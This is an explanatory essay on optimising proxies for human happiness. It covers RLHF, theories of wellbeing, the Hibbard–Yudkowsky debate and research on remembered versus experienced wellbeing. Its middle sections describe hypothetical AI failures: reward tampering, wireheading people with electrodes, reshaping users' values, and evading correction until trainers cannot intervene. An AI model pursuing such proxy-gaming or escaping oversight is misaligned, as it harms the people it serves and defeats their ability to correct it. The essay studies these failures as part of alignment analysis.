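# Optimising a Proxy for Human Happiness

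## What it means to optimise a stand-in for happiness

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system pursues in place of the thing people care about. Optimising a proxy for human happiness means building or training a system to raise a number, such as a count of smiles, a star rating or the minutes a person spends with an app, in the hope that people will be happier when it is higher. The subject belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, and it draws on the philosophy of wellbeing, which asks what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Its main concern is proxy failure, which occurs when pursuing the proxy leads to a bad outcome by the standard of what the proxy stands for.

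Suppose a company sells a home assistant and wants its customers to be happy. The software scores each evening by adding one point for every smile its camera detects and one for every cheerful word its microphone picks up. Over several months in one household, it learns that filling silences tends to raise the score. Then the user's father dies, and she comes home from the funeral wanting quiet. The assistant responds to her first silence with a joke, the next with a playlist she liked in the spring, and the one after that with a question about her day. It continues until she goes to bed. She smiles twice, out of politeness and in the hope that it will stop, and the software adds two points. A relative who read the log the next morning would find thirty-one attempts to cheer her up and little sign of neglect.

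Nothing in the device malfunctioned; the camera counted correctly and the assistant did what had worked before. One fault is that the score has no entry for rest or for being left alone. Another is that the software has a crude model of its user, meaning one that leaves out or cannot represent things that matter to her wellbeing. This model has no variable for bereavement, so the software treats silence from grief the same way as silence from boredom.

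### Objective, proxy, reward, policy

The objective is the outcome that people want from a system. In the home, they want the user's life, or at least her evening, to go well. Engineers also use "objective" for the formula that training maximises, so it is easy to mistake the formula for the goal. The reward is a number that the system receives for its actions, and the proxy usually enters training as this reward. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation.

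The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains reward and policy with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random. After many rounds of trial and error, it learns a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. This is an example of reinforcement learning, in which a system observes a state, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time.

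The thermostat also runs on a proxy, but a thermometer reading of 70 is very close to what the household asked for. No instrument can simply observe wellbeing, as *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper divides the work of designing for wellbeing into four jobs: deciding what it consists of in the particular setting, finding a way to measure it, devising actions that improve it, and optimising without drifting away from the goal. Each job can go wrong separately. Wellbeing also changes slowly while optimisation runs in fast cycles, so the home assistant totals its points every night even though mourning a parent can take years.

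Designers who tried to write the objective down in full would still end up with a proxy. According to the AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook section, a system meant to increase happiness might rely on a "general purpose wellbeing function", which would assign a number to every available action according to its effect on people's wellbeing. Whoever wrote this function would first have to decide how to weigh the pain of studying or exercising now against happiness later, how much the happiness of future people counts, and how much risk to take with any of it. The function would also have to cover a vast number of experiences. The textbook repeats the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a life of seventy years holds about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. Any function that people can actually build covers only a small part of this.

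### How people's ratings become a reward

For a chatbot, nobody can write even a rough reward by hand, since there is no formula for a good answer to a grieving person. Developers therefore learn the reward from people. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate or prefer. In outline it has four steps:

1. Developers take a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, and train it further on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to requests. In the early standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, this takes about 10,000 examples.
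2. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The same recipe uses roughly 100,000 prompts here.
3. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a learned function that scores a system's outputs. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one, by minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_chosen) − *r*(*x*, *y*_rejected)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.
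4. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

In the last step, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this step, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is too rough a guide to maximise without it.

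Several steps separate the score *r*(*x*, *y*) from a person's life going better. The score predicts which answer a labeller would choose. The labeller is often a contractor comparing answers in a controlled setting, and the method assumes, as Lambert puts it, that such choices mirror what later users will want. What users want may still differ from what is good for them. The standard set-up also treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode. The reward arrives when the answer ends, and the formula has no term for how the person fares the following week. Developers can extend the method to longer conversations, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes in its outline of how companies train assistants that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

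Training no longer relies on ratings alone. Developers now write specifications, which are long documents describing how a model should behave, and use language models to generate much of the training material (synthetic data). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses its specification at various stages of training. Claude uses the document to produce example conversations, responses, and rankings of possible responses, so a model can now do ranking that once required a human. Human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma and colleagues, and Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without human or model judgments because a program can check whether the answer is right, but there is no correct answer to check against when a model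 comforts someone.

A specification improves on a thumbs-up button because it can state the person's long-term good as a goal. But training still needs scores or examples, and a model that ranks two replies to the bereaved user can judge them only by the text of the conversation. A written goal also doesn't show how hard the developer works to make the model follow it, which Lambert considers a major unknown about all such documents.

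### Three theories of wellbeing

If the measuring problem went away and a designer could give a system any goal, which goal should it be? In everyday speech, "happiness" often means a passing feeling of contentment. Philosophers prefer "wellbeing", meaning what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to things like money that are good only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division of theories of wellbeing into three families.

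Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, using both words in a broad sense. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit me if I never enjoy it.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. On the standard version, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), the desire has to actually come true, and feeling satisfied is not enough. Someone who wants to have climbed Everest does not get what she wants by falsely believing that she did. Most desire theorists also refuse to count every desire. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person taking up a free, plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving each morning, with severe suffering if the craving goes unmet. She would satisfy many more desires than before, but few people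 think her life would be better. Some theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and others to the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, typically including friendship, knowledge and health, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Critics call this élitist. Defenders can answer by adding autonomy to the list, or by counting a good only when the person also takes some pleasure in it or wants it. They can also point out that being right about what is good for people does not by itself justify imposing it on them. This applies to machines as much as to governments, since a system with a perfectly accurate view of its user's good would still need further justification for overriding her.

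In an example from the philosopher John Rawls, a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If we add that counting bores her a little and that she would most enjoy spending her days sailing, the theories disagree about which life is best for her. A desire theorist who goes by informed desires has to accept that it is counting grass. A hedonist would say it is sailing. An objective list theorist who values knowledge and achievement would say it is doing mathematics, even if she no longer cares for it. Systems built on these theories would therefore steer her towards different lives.

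Such large disagreements are less common in practice. The Happier Lives Institute observes that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. We can also see that the assistant failed on the evening after the funeral without settling which theory is right. A hedonist can point to the woman's irritation on top of her grief, and a desire theorist to her wish for quiet. For a list theorist, time to mourn her father may well be part of having loved him. The theories matter more when designers choose what to measure, because a mood report suits a hedonist and a question about life satisfaction suits a desire theorist.

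### Four meanings of "making someone happy"

The instruction "make her happy" runs together at least four different achievements, and each of them could count as success on that evening.

The assistant can **produce a signal**. She smiles politely, the camera registers it, and the score goes up. It can **produce a feeling**, as when one of the songs makes her laugh and she feels lighter for a few minutes. It can **satisfy a wish**, in this case by going silent. Or it can **make her life go better**. Perhaps a call to the sister she has been avoiding would help her most over the coming months, though she has no wish to make it tonight.

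A recorded signal, a person's feelings, her wishes and whether her life went better differ in how easily a machine can detect them. The signal is already in the data. Feelings are private, so the software has to infer them or ask. Her wishes may show in what she says or does, though people often leave their wishes unspoken. Whether her life went better may become clear only much later, if ever. Designers who need a number every evening will tend to settle for the signal.

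How much the other three (good feelings, satisfied wishes and a better life) differ from one another depends partly on the theory of wellbeing. For a hedonist, a better life is one with better feelings in it, although an hour of laughter is a tiny part of the total. For a desire theorist, a better life is one in which more of a person's wishes are satisfied, but what she wants tonight may conflict with what she wants for her life as a whole. None of the three theories counts a detected smile as part of wellbeing, so whichever theory a designer holds, there is a gap between the signal and what a person feels, what she wants and how well her life goes.

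Some developers now draw similar distinctions in writing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the specification for its Claude models, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals, autonomy and wellbeing. If a user asks for a code fix and mentions that their boss will fire them without it, the fix is the immediate desire, while the stress concerns their wellbeing, and the model might or might not raise it. If the user wants the fix done in a way the model disagrees with, the model may voice its concern but should respect the user's decision. Anthropic also warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. The document leaves the model to judge how to balance these considerations.

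The later sections take up the gaps as follows, with the home assistant as the example.

| Section | Gap | In the home |
|---|---|---|
| The machine told to make people happy | Signal or feeling, pushed to the limit, against a better life | The assistant finds a way to keep her smiling permanently |
| Measured wellbeing and felt wellbeing | Signal against feeling | She smiles so that it will stop |
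| When raising an incomplete measure lowers wellbeing | Signal against a better life, when the measure omits something | Points for cheerfulness use up the time she needs for rest |
| Help that is attentive but unwelcome | Signal against wish | She wants quiet and gets songs |
| Approval in the moment and benefit afterwards | Signal or feeling now against a better life later | She enjoys hearing that she was right to quarrel with her sister |
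| When the system changes what the person wants | Wish against a better life, when the system has shaped the wish | She comes to prefer the assistant to her friends |
| Learning a richer model from the person's own responses | Signal against wish, and ways to narrow the gap | The assistant treats "not now" as evidence about what she wants |
| Later judgement as a target, and who decides | A better life against the person's own later verdict on it | A month on, she says which evenings helped |

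## The machine told to make people happy

Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about whether anyone should build a machine whose purpose is human happiness. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought it was the safest purpose a very intelligent machine could have. Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI and was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), thought such a machine would destroy the world. They mostly disagreed about whether the machine would learn what happiness is. In 2012 Hibbard admitted a mistake on a different point.

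The machine could fail in at least three ways. It may learn the wrong concept of happiness. It may learn the concept of felt wellbeing (how a person's experience feels to them) correctly but pursue it at the expense of everything else people care about. Or it may change people so that they are easier to satisfy. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other two unsolved.

### What Hibbard proposed

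In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines motives instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as their source of reward. The complex machines would learn to predict future happiness, and the predictions would also count as reward.

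The column already contained some warnings. A machine that maximised average happiness might score higher when unhappy people died, so Hibbard wanted it to act like a mother who values each of her children and attends to the one who needs it. He also saw that a machine designed to seek our company could become a menace to anyone who wished to be alone. He proposed rewarding it when people want to be with it, so that it would try to be good company without forcing itself on anyone. A rule like that would have helped the woman who came back from the funeral.

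Hibbard revised the plan twice. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. One set of processes learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when humans agree with it. A second set learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognises. The machine should weight the long term heavily, weight unhappiness above happiness, and keep counting the dead at the worst possible score, so that it never gains by killing a miserable person. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), he changed the target to people's expressions of "long-term life satisfaction" rather than short-term euphoria. He preferred this to a complex formula for wellbeing because it lets each person judge their own life.

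### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky's objection goes back at least to May 2003. In an email that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would meet the goal of a machine trained on happy faces and voices. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world in which happiness is linked to family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, and that it had never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

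Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a powerful AI built that way would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory because they made the machine clever enough to take over a galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

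Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way we would. Any superintelligence can see that a molecular smiley differs from a smiling woman, just as it can see that two photographs of the same woman differ, but that doesn't determine which of them it puts in the "happy" pile. He used the example again in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Trainers show the machine three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. Later they show it a fourth smile and two molecular smileys. A rule that accepts only the human smile and a rule that accepts all three both fit the training examples.

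Hibbard (2006) had a better answer to this than the charge of contradiction. People constantly rely on one another to classify things the same way, and they do so consistently enough to understand each other. If a capable learner is rewarded for classifying things as people do, it will learn to agree with them wherever they agree among themselves, and they all agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being.

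Yudkowsky's argument is easier to assess when broken into steps:

1. Trainers give the machine its concept of happiness by showing it labelled examples.
2. Many concepts fit those examples equally well but disagree about cases unlike them.
3. The machine comes to pursue whichever concept it has learned.
4. While the machine is weak, it can score well only by pleasing real people, so the trainers notice nothing wrong.
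5. Once it is powerful it can create cases unlike any of the examples, and some of these satisfy its concept far more cheaply than happy people do.
6. By then the trainers can no longer correct it.

It follows that the machine fills the world with things that count as happiness by its own concept and are worthless to us.

Premise 1 describes the 2001 plan accurately but only partly fits current practice. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rates its answers. That writing includes novels about grief and arguments about whether a drugged person is happy, so the model's concept of happiness is based on much more than labelled examples of smiles.

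Premise 2 rests on a counting argument. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. No realistic set of examples can single out one of these ways, so which one the learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The network sorted every test photograph correctly but then failed at the Pentagon, because the tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise clouds.

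A child also faces an astronomical number of possible rules and still learns what a smile is, so the number alone doesn't show that a machine would fail to. We have to build machines to find out whether their biases resemble ours, and on this Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. In the same essay he mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games. By 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contained a network that had learned from human games and then from playing against itself. Without looking ahead, the network won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source Go program of the day.

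His stronger example is Terri Schiavo, the severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. A machine could not learn whether switching off her life support was murder from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, however many it had, because nobody in ancient Greece had to think about such a case. Hibbard's consensus does not cover the new situations that technology creates, and a superintelligent machine would create many of them.

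I expect premise 4 to hold for most systems, since a machine with a good concept of happiness and one with a bad concept both start by telling jokes. Yudkowsky repeated the point in his 2015 answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, where the early smiles look like experimental proof that the method works. Trainers can test only the strange cases they have thought of.

Premise 5 includes molecular factories, which some readers may find far-fetched, but it doesn't depend on them. It only requires something that scores well and is easier to produce than human happiness. RLHF has a penalty term because ordinary training already finds such substitutes, in the form of answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

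Hibbard's 2004 revision was partly an answer to premise 6, since a machine that keeps relearning from people what happiness is should accept their corrections. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the corrections come too late. At first the machine cannot build molecular smileys, so nobody teaches it that they don't count, and once it can build them, "your frantic frowns are outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces". Making human agreement the reward only changes what the machine mass-produces, perhaps to tiny speakers that chirp "Good job!" His argument assumes a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable, which makes premise 6 the most speculative of the six. If machines gain power gradually, the trainers should see a few odd smileys while they can still intervene, unless the machine foresees this and waits.

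### Rewarding smiles and wanting smiles

Premise 3 has drawn the most interesting criticism in recent years. The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects that rewarding a machine for smiles doesn't necessarily produce a machine that wants smiles. Reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner expects this to produce a range of habits triggered by different situations, such as telling a joke when a person is near. An AI would need a single overriding concern with smiles to paralyse your face into a grin, and rewarding it for smiles doesn't establish that it has one.

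Some of Turner's critics accept this for simple systems but expect a more intelligent system's scattered habits to merge into large-scale goals. Others say they tell the story because nobody knows how to rule it out, not as a forecast. If we can't rule out that outcome, they argue, we can't rule out an equally bad one that nobody has imagined. This second reply concedes a good deal, because showing that a disaster is possible doesn't establish how likely it is.

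Turner's objection doesn't make the machine safe either. Nate Soares of MIRI describes two AIs that behave identically in training, where both tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people's troubles. The first cares about "making people happy", but its concept of this differs from ours in extreme cases. When it becomes powerful, it locks everyone in separate, well-defended cells and doses them heavily with opiates. The second never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other drives, including drives for energy and memory, which happened to balance in a way that produced kind behaviour. With more power the balance shifts, and it spends most of its resources on things that involve little happiness of any kind. The first machine needs a better concept of making people happy, but a better concept won't help with the second until its makers can get it to pursue a particular one.

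Today's language models understand "happiness" well enough to explain why people in cells on an opiate drip aren't happy in the sense we care about. This largely vindicates Hibbard on the learning of concepts. But Soares answers that a machine can know what we mean by happiness and still pursue something else. An AI could use an excellent model of the human concept to predict people, while training has given it a cruder target that might also be called "happiness".

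Matthew Barnett accepts that distinction in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argues that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could already judge outcomes roughly as people do, so developers now have a target to give a machine that they once seemed to lack. He does not accuse MIRI of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values. In a preface he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky insists that his argument was always about what it takes to make a superintelligence *want* the right thing.

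Both have a case. In 2008 Yudkowsky did describe the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", and machines have turned out to be much better at learning such boundaries than his essay suggests. Yet a model that judges ordinary outcomes sensibly can still misjudge a bizarre one, and a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. Better understanding therefore weakens premise 2 for familiar cases but does much less to weaken premises 3 and 5.

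### From smiles to electrodes

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes for the sake of argument that the machine learns exactly what a smile is. It still wires human faces into permanent grins and copies them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that the machine satisfies the stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who stated it.

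In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. When the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they tell it to make us happy instead, it implants electrodes in our pleasure centres. Bostrom adds that the AI may well understand that the programmers did not mean this, but it treats their intention only as a fact about them, because its goal is to make us happy.

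The paralysed faces only signal happiness and leave nobody any happier, whereas the electrodes may make people feel wonderful, so the failure is of a different kind. Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer* sketches the same progression from smiley faces to pleasure, to happiness and then to "true happiness", as it becomes harder to claim that we could *just* maximise the thing.

In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised the electrode version with Hibbard, suggesting that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that nobody would recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which both we and the machine would see in people who are active, love someone, and have meaningful work and good conversation. He asked why, if Powell could tell that people would not want the electrodes, a machine with an equally good model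 of people would install them. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine would act only on what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is part of how they express their emotions. This makes people's wishes evidence of their happiness, but gives those wishes no weight of their own when the two conflict.

### Would it be so bad?

A hedonist may ask what is wrong with the electrodes. The standard answer is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick described a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asked whether you should plug in for life, adding that others could plug in too, so you needn't stay out for their sake. He expected most of us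 to refuse. He wrote that we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. If so, something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

Most people refuse when asked. In a study by Dan Weijers (2014), 84% of students said no. But they may be refusing for the wrong reason. People tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias, and Nozick asks them to give up the only life they know.

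Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the question. He told students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and asked whether they wanted to go back to reality. Of those told nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay in the machine. Of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% stayed. In a third group, half stayed even though they were told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered as much as the refusals suggest, far more people should have wanted to leave.

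Weijers tried to remove the status quo. He asked students what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and a little over half chose the machine.

Hedonists can add that people may refuse because they imagine the machine breaking down or feel guilty about those they would leave behind, even when told to ignore these concerns. They can also argue that caring about real friends and achievements is usually a good way to enjoy life, so we would have come to care about them even if enjoyment were all that ultimately mattered. And refusing shows only what people want, which hedonists distinguish from what is good for them.

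These replies remove most of the argument's force as a quick refutation of hedonism, but they don't establish hedonism. About half of De Brigard's students wanted to leave a machine life they had no reason to think unpleasant, even though status quo bias favoured staying. Some may have been curious or disliked the thought of having been deceived, but it would be odd if none valued reality for itself.

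A designer doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle this. A machine that maximises felt wellbeing would plug in everybody, including those who would refuse, and people are so evenly divided on the choice that it is a bad one to make for them. Adding more values to the list helps only if the list is complete. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It gives us the same "best" day over and over. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers skilled enough to get that close could almost surely stop the machine before it escaped their control with an incomplete set of values.

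### Two kinds of wireheading

In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains through electrodes. The science fiction writer Larry Niven later called people with such an implant wireheads. Wireheading a person means stimulating their brain's reward system directly, so that the pleasure no longer depends on anything good happening to them.

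AI researchers also use the word for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever its camera detects a smile. It could make people laugh or drug them. It could also tape a photograph of a smiling face over the lens, or overwrite the memory location that stores its points, and then its score would no longer depend on the people. The robot might leave them alone, or it might be a danger to them because they could switch it off.

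Hibbard's 2012 conference paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* discusses this kind of behaviour. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that reinforcement-learning agents will choose to alter their own observations to collect more reward. Hibbard's remedy is to score the machine by its model of the world, inferred from everything it has seen and done. If such a robot tapes over its lens, its model includes the tape, so the robot doesn't infer that anyone is smiling. But it has just as much incentive to drug people, because its model would then correctly show them in ecstasy. Protecting the reward signal keeps the machine acting on people instead of its own sensors, but whether they benefit still depends on its goal.

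### What Hibbard conceded

In September 2012 Hibbard published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that a machine that valued people's long-term life satisfaction would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general problem to the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, but now called it moot.

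The concession is more damaging than the charge Hibbard had spent years rejecting. The problem can arise even if the machine classifies happiness exactly as humans do, so nothing he said about consensus helps. Changing the target from pleasure to life satisfaction doesn't help either, and may even invite the problem. A person with an electrode in her brain can be in bliss and still judge, if asked, that her life is going badly. But people judge their lives by their own standards. If the machine lowers hers, she can sincerely report that she is deeply satisfied with a life she would once have found empty.

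Hibbard's 2012 paper states the problem in symbols, which I simplify here. Let *z*₀ be the world when the machine starts to act and *z*′ a possible future. For a person *d*, let *h*(*z*′) be what she lives through in that future, and let *u* be the function by which she values it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The obvious way for the machine to score the future is

*u* at *z*′, applied to *h*(*z*′)

which is the mark she would give it herself once she is living in it. The machine can raise this number by improving *h*, her life, or by altering *u*, her values. Hibbard's correction is to use

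*u* at *z*₀, applied to *h*(*z*′)

so that the person as she is now judges the life she would lead then. Say she gives a life of constant light entertainment 0.3, and the machine could turn her into someone who gives it 1. The first formula scores that future at 1 and the second at 0.3, so under the second the machine gains nothing by changing her mind.

To get the number, the machine would have its model of each person as they are now explore a simulation of the future and rate it. It would then average everyone's ratings, with extra weight on raising low ones. Hibbard also fixes the list of people at the start, because otherwise the machine could raise the average by creating new people who are easy to please.

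The correction removes one incentive but leaves harder questions open. It relies on people's present values, which may rest on ignorance, and people change for good reasons as well as bad ones. A teenager's opinion of the life of a contented 40-year-old parent, for example, would be a poor guide to how good that life is. Looking back on the design, Hibbard (2019) explains that the machine would relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. This would keep it up to date, but it would also learn any changes in those values that its own actions had accidentally caused. Hibbard agrees with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that nobody should use AI to engineer human preferences, and he calls it "an interesting question" how people today would value a future in which their values have changed.

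## Measured wellbeing and felt wellbeing

Hibbard's formula assumes that the machine knows what a person's life is like for her and how she values it. A real system has to get both from an instrument, such as a question on a phone or a camera pointed at her face. Measured wellbeing is what the instrument records, and it can differ a good deal from felt wellbeing. On the evening after the funeral, the home assistant recorded two smiles from a woman who wanted it to stop. Psychologists and economists have studied the size of such gaps for decades, mostly in research unrelated to machines.

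### What the questionnaires ask

The most direct way to measure how people feel is to interrupt them and ask. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth used phone prompts to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" about three times a day for several weeks. They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, call this method, known as experience sampling, the gold standard for measuring emotional wellbeing. It hardly depends on memory, but it misses whatever happens between prompts, and people may well ignore the phone when they are crying or having too good a time. A momentary report also doesn't show whether a bad moment was worth having. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a woman in labour who is in great pain and extremely happy.

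Day reconstruction is less disruptive. A person divides the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the drive home, and rates how she felt during each. The researcher can then weight each rating by the length of the episode. This method covers the whole day in one sitting, but the ratings come from memory.

Life-satisfaction scales measure how people judge their lives, not how they feel from hour to hour. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), giving a total between 5 and 35. Someone exhausted by a new baby can score 30 after a week that felt unpleasant most of the time.

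The World Health Organization's WHO-5, a short clinical scale, asks how often each of five statements was true over the past two weeks, including "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". Answers run from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. A person who answers "more than half of the time" (3) to every statement scores 60. Clinicians often treat a score of 50 or less as a reason to check for depression. But a woman who has just lost her father will probably score low, and the score alone doesn't distinguish grief from depression.

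The choice between these instruments can change the answer to a research question. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* describes an American survey which found that, above an income of about $75,000, people who earned more rated their lives more highly but felt no better from day to day.

None of the scales suits a product that needs feedback every evening. Their designers wanted them to stay valid across times and places, and van der Maden and colleagues doubt that the scales fit technologies that quickly change what affects people's wellbeing. Users also don't want constant questions from a platform.

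### Experienced and remembered utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two things that we run together when we ask a friend how her holiday was. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of an episode as she lives through it. Remembered utility is how good or bad she judges the episode to have been afterwards. If someone rates her discomfort at regular intervals as *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ, the obvious measure of what she went through is the sum:

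total discomfort = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

More pain at the end can only increase this total. Memory works differently. In several experiments, people's later judgements came close to an average of the worst moment and the last one:

remembered discomfort ≈ (worst + last) / 2

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which participants read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as loud drilling. The participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The longer series has a higher total (19 against 15), but the average of its worst and last ratings is lower (6 against 8).

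To see whether people would choose more pain for themselves, Kahneman and his colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, during which the experimenter let the water warm to about 15°C, which still hurt. The students recorded their discomfort throughout on a dial from 0 to 14. After a minute, the readings for the two trials were almost identical, at 8.44 and 8.34. During the extra 30 seconds, the reading dropped by 2.65 points on average.

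The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose it, while the other 11 split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long trial, so constantly rating their discomfort had not caused the preference. On average the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer but did not use this information when choosing, and one said the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

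The cold-hand experiments used small samples, but patients show the same pattern. In the first colonoscopy study, patients rated their discomfort every minute during procedures that lasted 4 to 69 minutes. Their discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted how they judged the procedure, both straight afterwards and a month later, but the procedure's length did not. The doctors and nurses who watched also ignored its length, so asking an observer instead of the patient does not solve the problem.

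Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

| | Ordinary procedure | Extended procedure |
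|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort as remembered (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in memory are modest but clear. The evidence for a difference in return rates is weaker, because the difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. The trial better supports the claim that a gentle ending improves the memory of a procedure than the claim that people will accept a lot of extra pain for it, because the extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average.

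A machine that minimises moment-by-moment discomfort would take the student's hand out of the water after 60 seconds and remove the instrument as soon as the doctor had finished. A machine that maximises how favourably people remember the experience would leave both in longer. If the home assistant asked for a rating at bedtime, it could talk all evening when its user wanted quiet and still get a good rating by playing her favourite song at ten o'clock.

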